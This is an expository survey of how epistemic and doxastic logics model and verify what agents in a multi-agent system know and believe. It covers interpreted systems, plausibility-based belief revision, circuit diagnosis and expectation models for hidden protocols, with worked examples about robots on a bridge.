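# Modelling and verifying what agents believe about the multi-agent system they share

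## What it means for an agent to hold a belief about its system

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (robots, programs or people) that act in a shared environment, each with access to only part of what happens there. The agents still have to act on some view of the whole. A robot that drives onto a one-lane bridge counts on the bridge staying clear, and a bank's server that commits a payment counts on the other servers committing it too. Epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge) and doxastic logic (the logic of belief) define such attitudes precisely enough for a model checker to test them. A model checker is a program that decides automatically whether a formula holds in a model of a system. Both logics rest on an idea that goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. As van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), an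 agent considers possible a number of situations that fit its information, and it knows or believes a statement if the statement is true in all of them.

That leaves open what the situations are and which of them a given agent considers possible. For systems of interacting components, the usual answer to both questions is the interpreted system, a model that *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* credits to Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi.

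### States, runs and protocols

An agent's local state is everything it has access to at one moment, including its sensor readings, its memory and its clock if it has one. The environment's state is everything else that matters to the system but is in no agent's local state. *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi) gives the example of messages in transit. A global state consists of the environment's state and every agent's local state at one moment.

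A run is one complete history of the system, represented by a function r that assigns a global state r(n) to each time n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point (r, n) is a run together with a time. An interpreted system is a set of runs with a record of which basic facts, such as "robot 2 is on the bridge", hold at each point.

The runs are all the histories that the agents' protocols and the environment's possible actions allow. A protocol fixes which actions an agent may take in each of its local states. There are usually many runs, because protocols leave choices open and environments are unpredictable. Since nobody can write down an infinite list of infinite histories, designers usually draw a graph instead, as Jamroga and Penczek explain in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*. Its nodes are global states, its arrows are the possible steps, and every path through it is a run.

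The running example is a small system in which two robots approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. At time 0 both are off the bridge. Robot 1 is on it at time 1 and off it at time 2. Robot 2's protocol is to enter at time 2. A sound robot 2 follows the protocol, while a faulty one enters at either time 1 or time 2, so the system has three runs. If both robots are on the bridge at once, they collide and the run ends.

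| Run | Robot 2 | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | sound | bridge empty | robot 1 on the bridge | robot 2 on the bridge |
| r2 | faulty | bridge empty | robot 1 on the bridge | robot 2 on the bridge |
| r3 | faulty | bridge empty | both on the bridge: collision | (run has ended) |

Robot 1's local state contains the time, its own position, and whether robot 2 is on the bridge. Robot 2's contains the time and its own position. Whether robot 2 is sound belongs to the environment's state, so neither robot has access to it. (Halpern and colleagues let every run go on for ever. The bridge runs are finite, and a claim about the future of one of them concerns only the moments it still has.)

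### Knowledge and belief

Two points are indistinguishable to agent i if i has the same local state in both. The formula K_i φ, "agent i knows φ", is true at a point (r, n) if and only if φ is true at every point that i cannot distinguish from (r, n). For example, suppose robot 1 is at time 1 in run r1. It has the same local state at (r1, 1) and (r2, 1), but a different one at (r3, 1), where robot 2 is on the bridge with it. So robot 1 knows that robot 2 is off the bridge. It does not know that robot 2 is sound, because robot 2 is faulty at (r2, 1). It will never find out, because its local state is the same in r1 and r2 at every time.

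An outside observer ascribes knowledge in this sense to an agent. Robot 1 knows φ if its local state occurs only at points where φ holds, even if it computes nothing and stores no sentence.

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation on the points of the system. Every point matches itself (reflexivity), if one point matches another then the second matches the first (symmetry), and if a first point matches a second and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third (transitivity). The relation divides the points into separate blocks, one for each local state of the agent. This is why logicians working with interpreted systems use S5, the logic of equivalence relations, for knowledge. They don't have to defend each axiom as a claim about minds, because the axioms follow from how the model is built. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with two processors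 and three variables x, y and z, each 0 or 1. Processor a reads x and y, and processor b reads y and z. Processor a therefore cannot tell the state 010 from 011, which differ only in z. This list of who reads what is enough to work out everything each processor knows.

Belief has to be modelled differently from knowledge, because beliefs can be false. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, start from the reasonable but sometimes wrong assumptions that anyone must make in order to act, such as that the corridor is clear or that the car is still where its owner parked it. B_i φ, "agent i believes φ", is true when φ is true at every point that agent i takes seriously, and these points may not include the actual one. This truth condition has the same form as the one for K_i φ, but uses another relation in place of indistinguishability. One way to choose the points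 is to use a plausibility order, which ranks runs by how seriously the agent takes them.

The relation for belief therefore need not be reflexive. Logicians usually still require it to be serial, transitive and Euclidean, which gives the logic KD45. In the table, □ stands for either K_i or B_i, and "possible" means possible according to agent i.

| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the relation | Logic |
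|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | The agent draws the consequences of what it knows or believes | none | both |
| T | K_i φ → φ | Whatever the agent knows is true | reflexive: the actual point is possible | S5 only |
| D | ¬B_i(φ ∧ ¬φ) | The agent does not believe a contradiction | serial: at least one point is possible | both (in S5 it follows from T) |
| 4 | □φ → □□φ | The agent knows what it knows, or believes that it believes what it believes | transitive: if t is possible at s, and u at t, then u is possible at s | both |
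| 5 | ¬□φ → □¬□φ | The agent knows what it does not know, or believes that it does not believe what it does not believe | Euclidean: if t and u are both possible at s, then u is possible at t | both |

Parts of S5 are hard to accept as a description of real reasoners, as van Ditmarsch and colleagues acknowledge. Axiom K, together with the rule that agents know every logical truth, makes agents logically omniscient. An agent that knows today's date and the rules of the calendar also knows which day of the week 26 July 5018 will be, without having worked it out. Cryptography is useful because real intruders cannot factor a large number in reasonable time, even though the factors follow from the number. Axiom 5 is the most debatable. Someone who has never heard of a certain paradox does not know what it is, but they hardly know that they do not know it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues defend S5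 as a useful idealisation for distributed computing and economics. Their defence is sound enough for the bridge, where what matters is which facts robot 1's local state settles, but S5 gives the wrong answers for an agent that has difficulty working out what follows from what it knows.

*Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) adopts three principles to connect knowledge and belief: an agent believes whatever it knows, knows what it believes, and knows what it does not believe. The agent then picks out a non-empty part of each block of indistinguishable points and believes whatever holds throughout that part. This choice depends only on its local state, so it always knows what it believes. The paper also proves that, under these principles, the belief relation determines the knowledge relation: if every point is linked to the points the agent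 picks out there, the groups of points connected by these links are exactly the blocks.

Suppose robot 1 trusts robot 2. At time 0 it cannot tell the three runs apart, but it takes only r1 seriously, so it believes that robot 2 is sound. This belief is true in r1, although robot 1 does not know that it is, and false in r2 and r3. At time 1 in r3, robot 1 sees robot 2 on the bridge, and only the point (r3, 1) fits what it sees. Because the belief relation is serial, robot 1 must take at least one point seriously, so it now takes r3 seriously and no longer believes that robot 2 is sound.

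### Beliefs about behaviour over time

The beliefs so far have concerned a single moment. Describing behaviour over time requires temporal operators. G φ ("always") is true at a point if φ is true there and at every later point of the same run. F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true there or at some later point of that run. X φ means that φ is true at the next moment, and φ U ψ means that ψ will come true and that φ holds until it does. A belief about the overall behaviour of a system is a belief whose content is a temporal formula about the whole system. An example is the belief that there will never be a collision, G(no collision), which concerns both robots and the rest of the run. The belief that robot 2 is off the bridge does not qualify, because it concerns one robot at one moment.

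At time 0, robot 1's local state is the same in runs r1, r2 and r3, so it knows exactly those formulas that are true at time 0 in all three. It knows that robot 2 will get onto the bridge at some point, because F(robot 2 on the bridge) is true in every run. It does not know G(no collision), which is true at (r1, 0) and (r2, 0) but false at (r3, 0). It lacks this knowledge even in r1, where robot 2 is sound and no collision could happen. If robot 1 finds itself alone on the bridge at time 1, the only points still possible are (r1, 1) and (r2, 1). No collision lies ahead in either, so robot 1 now knows G(no collision), but only after it has driven onto the bridge.

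The order of temporal operators matters even without knowledge or belief. Jamroga and Penczek describe a carriage that two robots push round through three positions. If the carriage keeps circling, it always returns to position 0, so GF(position 0) is true, but it never stays there for good, so FG(position 0) is false. The order of G and the operators for knowledge and belief matters more to a designer, because the wrong order can go unnoticed. K_1 G(no collision) means that robot 1 knows now that there will never be a collision. G K_1(no collision) means that at every moment from now on, robot 1 will know that there is no collision at that moment. At time 0 in r1 the second formula is true, because the bridge is empty at time 0 in all three runs and robot 1 can see at times 1 and 2 that there is no collision. The first formula is false at the same point, as just shown. A good collision sensor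 is enough to make G K_1(no collision) true, but a robot deciding whether to drive on needs K_1 G(no collision). A designer who mistook the first of these for the second would have verified the sensor without checking whether the robot knows it can cross safely.

With belief, B_1 G(no collision) does not imply G B_1(no collision) either, because an agent can believe now that something will always hold and later stop believing it. Let robot 1 trust robot 2 as before, and let the actual run be r3. At time 0 robot 1 takes only r1 seriously, so it believes that there will never be a collision, and B_1 G(no collision) is true. At time 1 it is in a collision and sees this. From then on it no longer believes that there is no collision, so G B_1(no collision) was false at time 0.

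Knowledge is steadier than belief, provided that agents do not forget. An agent has perfect recall if its local state encodes everything that has happened from its point of view. For such agents Halpern and colleagues give the principle K_i G φ → G K_i φ, meaning that if agent i knows that φ will always hold, it will always know that φ holds. This is because an agent with perfect recall never again considers possible a run that it has ruled out. The principle fails for agents that forget. Adding it to the axioms for knowledge and for time does not completely capture perfect recall, contrary to a conjecture in an early draft of the standard textbook in the field. A complete system needs a stronger and less readable axiom. If the agents also share a clock, as the robots do, a simpler principle is enough: if an agent knows that φ will hold at the next moment, then at the next moment it will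 know that φ holds. No matching principle for belief follows from KD45, since the points that an agent takes seriously at one moment need not have any connection with those it took seriously the moment before.

The formulas so far describe single runs. To describe what the system could still do, a designer may also use the path quantifiers A ("on every continuation") and E ("on at least one continuation"). The continuations of a point (r, n) are the runs that have the same global states as r up to time n. AG φ means that φ always holds, whatever happens, and EF φ means that φ could still come about. At time 0, r2 and r3 have the same global state, with robot 2 faulty and the bridge empty, so a collision could still happen in r2 and EF(collision) is true. In r1, robot 2 is sound and no other run starts from the same global state, so AG(no collision) is true.

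Possibility in this sense differs from what is possible for all an agent knows. A collision is impossible in r1, but robot 1 cannot rule out r3, so for all it knows a collision may still happen. Robot 1 also does not know that a collision is possible, because it cannot rule out r1. The sentence "the robot considers a collision possible" could therefore be expressed by any of several formulas, and whether it is true depends on which one is chosen.

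### Everyone knows the model

Jamroga and Penczek remark that models of this kind usually represent the view of an omniscient outside observer, most often the system's designer. The three bridge runs are the designer's list, but the truth condition for K_1 uses the same list to determine what robot 1 knows.

Suppose the statement "if robot 2 is sound, it is off the bridge at time 1" is true at every point of the system. It is then true at every point that robot 1 considers possible, so robot 1 knows it. Since robot 1 knows it at every point of the system, robot 2 knows that robot 1 knows it, robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows this, and so on without end. The statement is therefore common knowledge between them. More generally, according to Halpern and colleagues, a formula is common knowledge at a point if it holds at every point reachable by steps between points that some agent cannot tell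 apart. Any formula that holds throughout the model meets this condition. The robots know the rule for sound robots because the designer wrote down no run that breaks it, even though they received no message about the rule and their local states don't record it.

The effect remains when we switch from knowledge to belief, since the points that an agent takes seriously also come from the list. An agent can be mistaken about which listed run is the actual one, but not about which runs are listed. For example, a trusting robot 1 may wrongly dismiss r3, but it cannot take seriously a run in which a faulty robot 2 enters at time 0 or never enters, because the model has no such run.

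Familiar examples rely heavily on this assumption. In the muddy children puzzle, two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know their own state. Both say no, and each then concludes that their own forehead is muddy, because a child who was the only muddy one would have seen a clean forehead and said yes. The argument works only if each child knows how the other would have reasoned in each possible case. The standard solution ensures this by assuming that the model itself is common knowledge, as *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022) points out.

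Artemov (2016), in *Knowing the Model*, calls common knowledge of the model a "hidden (and overlooked) assumption" of epistemic logic. In his example, Bob tosses a coin and Ann knows that it will land heads or tails. She is unaware of a further condition Q, say that the stakes are higher than she can afford, which holds whichever way the coin lands. The usual truth condition for knowledge counts Ann as knowing whatever is true in all the states she considers possible. If the model contains only the two real possibilities, Q is true in both, so the condition wrongly implies that Ann knows Q. Adding two fictional states in which Q fails removes that implication, but the model then describes someone who is wondering about the stakes. Neither model describes Ann, who has never considered the question. More generally, Artemov proves that, throughout the collection of all states compatible with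 a set of assumptions, "true in all the states the agent considers possible" coincides with "known" exactly when the assumptions imply that they are themselves common knowledge.

One approach keeps the standard models, taking one and deleting its fictional states afterwards. Other formalisms give each agent its own description of the system, which may be wrong. Where agents instead share the designer's description, what they count as knowing depends on how good the designer's list of possible runs is. Suppose the designer of the bridge had not thought of a robot that enters early, and had written down only r1 and r2. At time 0, no run that robot 1 considers possible would include a later collision, so a model checker would report that robot 1 knows the crossing is safe. Robot 1's sensors and program would be unchanged, and a faulty robot 2 could still drive onto the bridge at time 1.

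## Belief as what holds in the most plausible runs

KD45 lets an agent base its beliefs on a new selection of runs at every moment, provided they fit its information. Friedman and Halpern remove this freedom by giving each agent a plausibility ranking of whole runs. As time passes, the agent drops the runs that its observations rule out, and at each moment it believes whatever holds in the most plausible remaining runs.

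### Plausibility measures

A plausibility measure, written Pl, assigns a value to every set of runs. Probabilities are numbers from 0 to 1, but plausibility values need only be partially ordered, so two sets of runs may be incomparable. The empty set has the lowest value, the set of all runs has the highest, and a set is at least as plausible as any of its subsets. There is no rule for adding values. Every probability measure is a plausibility measure, and so is a ranking by degree of surprise, which gives each run a whole number (0 if unsurprising, higher if more surprising) and gives each set the number of its least surprising member.

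An agent believes φ if the runs in which φ is true are together more plausible than the runs in which φ is false. With some measures of plausibility, such as probability, an agent's beliefs can then contradict each other. Suppose robot 1 gives r1, r2 and r3 a probability of 1/3 each. "Robot 2 is faulty" is true in r2 and r3, and "there will be no collision" is true in r1 and r2, so each has probability 2/3 and robot 1 believes both. But the two are true together only in r2, which has probability 1/3, so robot 1 also believes that they are not both true. A stricter threshold does not prevent this in larger systems. If there are a thousand equally likely runs and belief requires a probability of 0.99, the agent believes of each run that it is not the actual one.

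To rule this out, Friedman and Halpern require the following of any three sets of runs A, B and C that have no members in common:

If Pl(A ∪ B) > Pl(C) and Pl(A ∪ C) > Pl(B), then Pl(A) > Pl(B ∪ C).

Let A contain the runs in which φ and ψ are both true, B those in which φ is true and ψ is false, and C those in which φ is false. If the agent believes φ, then A ∪ B is more plausible than C. If it also believes ψ, then A ∪ C is more plausible than B, because A ∪ C includes every run in which ψ is true and B includes none. The condition then makes A more plausible than B ∪ C, so the agent believes the conjunction of φ and ψ. The equal probabilities on the bridge violate the condition when A = {r2}, B = {r3} and C = {r1}. Degrees of surprise always satisfy it, because if the first two comparisons hold, the least surprising run can only be in A.

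A finite system that meets the condition has exactly one smallest set of runs that is more plausible than all the other runs together. These are the most plausible runs, and the agent believes exactly what holds in all of them. Infinite systems may have no such set. In an example from the same paper, the possible worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and higher-numbered worlds are more plausible. For every number n, the agent believes that the actual world's number is at least n. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, but no world makes them all true.

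In full, B_i φ means that agent i *knows* that φ is more plausible than its negation. "Knows" matters when an agent is unsure which plausibility ranking applies. Suppose Alice visits an island with two tribes, one whose members usually tell the truth and one whose members usually lie, and she meets Bob without knowing which tribe he belongs to. Whatever he tells her is more plausible than its negation if he is from the truthful tribe, and less plausible if he is from the other. She considers both cases possible, so she neither believes nor disbelieves him on his word alone. The robots on the bridge know which ranking applies, so they believe whatever is true in the most plausible runs.

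### Conditioning on observations

Each agent starts with a prior, a plausibility measure over all the runs. Whenever it learns something, it conditions the prior on C, the set of runs it still considers possible, so that Pl(A | C) ≤ Pl(B | C) if and only if Pl(A ∩ C) ≤ Pl(B ∩ C). The agent thus discards the runs outside C and leaves the order of the others unchanged. Friedman and Halpern regard this as the smallest change that takes in the new information. The ranking has to cover runs rather than points, because an agent with a clock considers only time-0 points possible at time 0 and only time-1 points possible at time 1. These sets are disjoint, so discarding points from the first cannot produce the second.

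If robot 1 ranks the bridge runs by the number of faulty robots in them, run r1 has degree of surprise 0, and r2 and r3 have degree 1. At time 0, r1 is the most plausible run, so robot 1 is the trusting robot described earlier, which believes that robot 2 is sound and that there will be no collision.

In r3 both beliefs are false, and robot 1 gives them up at time 1, when it sees robot 2 on the bridge and can rule out r1 and r2. In r2, robot 1 sees nothing unusual at time 1, so it discards r3 and keeps r1 and r2 in their old order. For the rest of the run, it therefore continues to believe falsely that robot 2 is sound.

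If robot 1 had been certain at the start that robot 2 was sound, it could not have made the revision in r3 using probability. Runs r2 and r3 would have had probability 0, and conditioning on an event of probability 0 means dividing by 0. The usual remedy is to give every relevant event a small positive probability. A plausibility order does not need this adjustment, because r3 can be ranked below r1 and still be available to robot 1 when the more plausible runs are ruled out.

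The prior also determines how the agent will react to each possible observation. A designer can tell from the ranking at time 0 that robot 1 will believe robot 2 is faulty if it sees robot 2 on the bridge at time 1, though robot 1 does not expect this to happen. For facts that do not change during a run, such as whether robot 2 is sound, Friedman and Halpern prove that an agent believes φ now exactly if it believes that it will believe φ at the next moment. The agent may therefore change its mind about such a fact, but it never believes beforehand that it will. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own ranking, that any two sets of runs are comparable, and that only finitely many observations are possible at each step.

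### Diagnosing a faulty circuit

The main worked example in both of Friedman and Halpern's papers is an agent that looks for faults in a circuit. The circuit adds three binary digits and outputs a sum digit and a carry digit. It has five gates:

- X1 outputs 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is 1.
- X2 does the same for X1's output and the third input, and its output is the sum digit.
- A1 outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both 1.
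- A2 outputs 1 if X1's output and the third input are both 1.
- O1 outputs 1 if A1 or A2 does, and its output is the carry digit.

The agent sets the inputs and sees the two outputs, but not the signals between the gates. Its local state lists the tests so far and their results. The environment's state contains the value on every line and the set of faulty gates, called the failure set, which stays the same throughout a run. Sound gates behave correctly, and faulty ones may output anything. The agent considers runs with fewer faulty gates more plausible.

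Suppose the agent carries out three tests in a row. Tests 1 and 2 are from the original example, and test 3 is an addition that illustrates the rule again.

| Test | Inputs | Correct sum and carry | Observed sum and carry | Failure sets the agent takes seriously afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | the empty set |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | {X1} |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | {X1, A1}, {X1, A2}, {X1, O1}, {X2, A2}, {X2, O1} |

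After test 1, the agent believes that the circuit has no faults. It does not know this, because A2 could be faulty without affecting the result. A1 outputs 1 on these inputs, which is enough to make the carry 1.

In test 2 both outputs are wrong, so there must be a fault. A fault in X1 alone could explain the result. If X1 outputs 0 instead of 1, X2 outputs 1, A2 outputs 0, and both final digits match the observed result. Faults in X2 and O1, or in X2 and A2, would also explain it, but both explanations need two faulty gates. The agent therefore believes that X1 is faulty and everything else is sound.

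Test 3 rules this out, because a fault in X1 alone cannot produce a carry of 1 when all inputs are 0. No other single fault fits all three tests, so the agent considers pairs of faults, and five of these fit. Two of them, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, already fitted after test 2, but the agent set them aside then as less plausible.

Friedman and Halpern prove that, in general, if a result fits at least one of the agent's current explanations, the agent keeps the explanations that fit and adds none. If the result fits none of them, the agent replaces them all with the smallest failure sets that fit everything observed so far, which are always larger than the sets they replace.

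The ranking in this example can be derived from probabilities. If each of n gates fails independently with probability ε, a failure set of k gates has probability ε^k(1 − ε)^(n − k). As ε approaches 0, the probability of any larger failure set becomes negligible compared with that of any smaller one, which gives exactly the ranking by number of faults. But this argument assumes that all gates are equally reliable. If their failure probabilities are all small but may shrink at different rates, two faults in unreliable gates could be likelier than one fault in a reliable gate. A failure set is then less plausible only than its own proper subsets, and {X1} and {X2, O1} are incomparable. With this ranking, an agent that has seen the result of test 2 believes only that the failure set is one of {X1}, {X2, O1} and {X2, A2}. It has the same evidence and knowledge as the agent that counts faults,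 but it does not conclude that X1 is faulty.

### Revision and update

As the agent in the example tests the gates, its beliefs about them change but the gates do not. Learning about an unchanged world is called belief revision. Its standard postulates come from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM), whose theory grew out of the question of how scientists should change their minds about the laws of physics. According to these postulates, an agent accepts what it learns. If the new statement is consistent with its old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds only what follows from those beliefs and the new statement together.

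Belief update originated in database research and deals with news that the world has changed. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern give the example of a database that lists table 7 in office 1 and then receives an entry placing it in office 2. The new entry means that the old record was wrong if it is read as a revision, or that someone has moved the table if it is read as an update.

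Revision and update can differ even when the new information is consistent with what the agent already believes. Suppose an agent believes that exactly one of tables 7 and 8 is in office 1, and then learns that table 7 is there. If it revises its beliefs, it concludes that table 8 is not there. Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update require the agent to consider each possibility separately. If table 7 was already in the office, nothing has changed and table 8 is somewhere else. If table 8 was there, someone has brought table 7 in, and table 8 is presumably still there. The agent therefore has no belief about whether table 8 is in the office.

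Friedman and Halpern obtain both revision and update by conditioning, using different priors. Under the prior for revision, the agent fully believes that the facts in question never change during a run. The prior for update allows them to change but gives the most plausibility to runs in which abnormal events happen as late as possible, so the agent explains a surprise by a recent change. Revision requires only the facts the agent reasons about to stay fixed, so the world itself can still change. For example, "the block is on the table at time 0" cannot become false, even if the block later moves. If the designer adds a time to every fact, a system for update satisfies all the conditions for revision except that some runs may be incomparable.

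An agent in a running system usually has to revise and update its beliefs at the same time. When robot 1 sees robot 2 on the bridge in r3, it updates its belief about robot 2's position, which has changed, and doesn't conclude that robot 2 was already there at time 0. It also concludes that robot 2 was faulty from the start, so it revises its belief about robot 2's soundness, which has not changed. Robot 1 does both simply by discarding r1 and r2. A designer who gave it only an operator for revision, or only one for update, would first have to separate the facts that can change from those that cannot.

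The postulates also depend on assumptions that real systems often violate. One is that an agent learns nothing from an observation beyond its content. Someone trekking in Nepal who learns that it is raining in Boston also learns something about Nepal, perhaps that it has cable television. Conditioning can handle this, because the agent conditions on having made the observation. The circuit example fails the conditions for revision, since the values on the lines change from test to test and the agent never observes a fault directly. Update has trouble with irreversible changes, because its postulates imply that an agent that believes a vase is broken could consistently learn that it has become whole again. In a system of runs, the designer leaves out any run in which a broken vase mends itself or two robots drive on after colliding.

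### Where the ranking comes from

The relation for knowledge follows from the agents' local states, but the system's program and sensors don't determine the ranking. If robot 1 ranked the faulty runs above r1, it would start out believing that robot 2 is faulty. In r1 it would see an empty bridge at time 1, discard r3, and still believe that robot 2 is faulty for the rest of the run, even though robot 2 is sound. Its protocol and knowledge would be the same as under the original ranking. So when a model checker evaluates a formula that contains B_1, the result depends on both the system and a ranking that someone has supplied.

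The main difficulty is supplying a plausibility measure over runs. Friedman and Halpern point out that even a system with two global states can have uncountably many runs, because each run is an infinite sequence of states. With a prior, the designer at least needs only one measure for each agent instead of a new one at every point. Friedman and Halpern compare choosing the prior to choosing a prior probability, which every Bayesian has to do, and note that many applications have a natural candidate.

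For larger systems, they point to plausibility versions of independence and Markov chains, which they develop elsewhere. In the circuit, five gates have 32 possible failure sets, and assuming that the gates fail independently and are equally reliable is enough to rank all 32. A Markov assumption makes the plausibility of the next global state depend only on the present one, so the designer ranks single steps instead of whole runs. In a simple version, each step has a degree of surprise, and a run's degree is the sum over its steps. Two global states allow only four different steps, so four numbers are enough to rank all the runs. Runs with infinitely many surprising steps all have infinite degree and therefore rank equally. This does no harm as long as every state has at least one unsurprising next step, because the agent then always has a run of finite degree to consider.

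Such assumptions make the task manageable, but they may not hold for the system. Robots that run the same software can all fail because of one bug. Suppose a supervising program sees behaviour that could come either from one broken sensor or from a bug that two robots share. If it ranks runs by the number of faulty parts and treats faults as independent, it will believe the sensor is broken, however common such bugs are. Its reasoning is sound given that ranking, so the mistake can be found only by comparing the ranking with how the robots actually fail.

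### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

When there are several agents, each has its own ranking, and the definitions already given determine what they believe about one another. Suppose robot 2 ranks the bridge runs as robot 1 does. At time 1 in r3, robot 2 is on the bridge, and r3 is the only run that fits its local state. In r3, robot 1 has seen robot 2 and believes that it is faulty. Robot 2 therefore believes that robot 1 believes this, although robot 2 has no sensor for robot 1's beliefs.

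Programs for epistemic planning, which choose actions partly for their effect on what agents believe, usually work without rankings. They keep a single model of which states each agent considers possible and update it after every action. The model does not determine what an agent should believe when one of its beliefs turns out to be false, so the designer needs a separate rule for that. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) adapts the AGM postulates, and the usual postulates for repeated revision, to test such rules. The adapted postulates constrain how agents' beliefs about the world may change, but not how their beliefs about other agents' beliefs may change.

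This omission has consequences even in a small case. Suppose agents a and b both believe p, and this is common belief between them. Agent a then comes to believe that p is false. Full-meet revision, one of the rules Thielscher and Son examine, discards everything when a new belief contradicts an old one. It starts again from a model in which it is common knowledge that nobody believes anything except logical truths, and then adds a's new belief. As a result, b stops believing p although it has learned nothing, and it wrongly comes to believe that a does not believe p to be false. Full-meet revision nevertheless satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates.

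Another of their rules satisfies every postulate in the study, including those for repeated revision, provided that the single-agent rule inside it satisfies the classical ones. It changes what a believes about p and treats the event as one that b did not notice, so b goes on believing that a believes p. This is right if a made its discovery in private but wrong if b was watching. The postulates cannot distinguish these cases, and Thielscher and Son leave postulates for beliefs about beliefs to future work.

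In a system of runs, a private discovery by a and a public one leave b in different local states. If b saw what a saw, b discards the runs in which a saw something else and updates its beliefs about a. But b can work out a's new beliefs correctly only if it is also right about how a ranks the possibilities. On the bridge this is guaranteed, because the rankings are part of the model that both robots share. Friedman and Halpern's framework also lets an agent's prior differ from run to run, so a designer can make robot 2 unsure how trusting robot 1 is by adding runs in which robot 1 ranks the possibilities differently.

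## Agents that have a wrong description of the system

Robot 1 can be wrong about robot 2 and still recover, because its ranking includes the run it did not expect. In a real system, an agent's description of the system may leave out what actually happens, because the agent does not know a rule that the others follow or relies on a false one. The usual assumption, that every agent knows the model, excludes such agents. To represent them, a designer has to model the actual system separately from the agent's description of it.

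### Expectations attached to states

van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Hidden Protocols*, study agents who see what others do but may not know the protocol behind it. Their expectation models are ordinary models for knowledge in which each state also carries a set of finite sequences of actions, the observations to expect if that state is the actual one. The set may be infinite, so the designer writes it as a regular expression, in which a·b means a followed by b, a + b means a or b, and a* means any number of a's, including none.

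When the agents observe a sequence of actions, they eliminate every state that has no expected sequence beginning with those actions. Each remaining state keeps only the expected sequences that begin with the observed actions, and those actions are removed from the front of each sequence. The formula [π]φ means that φ holds after every observation that matches the expression π and that the actual state allows.

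For example, Dutch people often greet each other with three kisses (left·right·left), while other Europeans usually stop at two (left·right). Someone who wonders whether Simon has Dutch connections learns nothing from the first two kisses, because they are expected whether or not he has them. A third kiss rules out the state in which he has none. On the bridge, robot 1 would expect wait·enter if robot 2 is sound and wait·enter + enter if it is faulty. Seeing robot 2 enter without waiting rules out the sound state, but seeing it wait rules out neither state.

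Expectations come from protocols, such as the rule for kissing, ?dutch·left·right·left + ?¬dutch·left·right, where the question mark introduces a condition. If everyone knows the protocol, states with the same facts must carry the same expectations. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also prove the converse, that a single commonly known protocol can produce any model in which states with the same facts carry the same expectations.

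If some agents do not know the protocol, the designer lists several candidate protocols and specifies which of them each agent can tell apart. Each new state pairs an old state with a candidate protocol, and an agent can tell two pairs apart if it can tell apart either their states or their protocols. In the paper's example, set in a 1950s café where "musical" is a code word for "gay", Kate, who is gay, tells Jane and Ann that she is musical and likes the voice of the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Jane knows the code. Ann cannot tell whether Kate is using it or just chatting, in which case Kate might say the same thing whether or not she is gay. Kate's remark removes only the pair in which she uses the code and is not gay. Jane then knows that Kate is gay, but Ann knows neither whether Kate is gay nor whether Jane knows.

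In the story, however, Ann hears a remark about music and suspects nothing, whereas in the model she considers a code possible. The model cannot represent an unsuspecting Ann because indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so every agent considers the actual state possible, including the actual protocol. This means that an agent can be ignorant of a hidden protocol but not wrong about it.

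This limitation also affects an example in which an agent is meant to be unaware of something. *On Simple Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes two children watching a robot vacuum cleaner that is heading either for its power source at the bottom left or for a disposal area at the top right. Alice knows about a glitch that can cause a wrong step on the way to the disposal area, but Bob does not. When the cleaner is heading for the power source and moves one step left, Bob correctly concludes that it is going there, while Alice still considers both destinations possible. Suppose instead that the cleaner is heading for the disposal area and has just made a wrong step. Bob should now wrongly conclude that it is going to the power source, but the model does not allow this. Indistinguishability is symmetric, so if Bob rules out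 the glitch when the cleaner is heading for the power source, he must also rule out the power source as its destination when the glitch has occurred.

### Checking what observations reveal

The logic of K_i and [π] on these models is called public observation logic because every agent sees every action. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Verifying Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* that model checking for this logic is PSPACE-complete. This means that a program can do it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the model and the formula, though it may take exponential time, and that the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved in polynomial memory.

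An expression with a star covers infinitely many sequences, so the procedure turns each expression into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that reads a sequence one action at a time. What an agent should still expect after an observation depends only on which states the automaton may have reached. This leaves only finitely many updated models to examine, and the procedure never has to store them all.

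Simpler formulas are enough for many purposes. To check that a given plan leaves the right agents informed, a designer only needs expressions that are single fixed sequences. To check whether such a plan exists, the designer needs formulas of the form "some observation leads to φ". Leaving out the star limits the search to plans of bounded length.

A designer who has no complete model can instead ask whether a conclusion follows from what is known about the agents' expectations. This amounts to asking whether some model makes a given formula true. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, this problem is NP-complete for one agent and fixed sequences, PSPACE-complete for several agents and fixed sequences, and NEXPTIME-complete for several agents and all expressions without a star. In the last case, no program can answer every instance in polynomial time.

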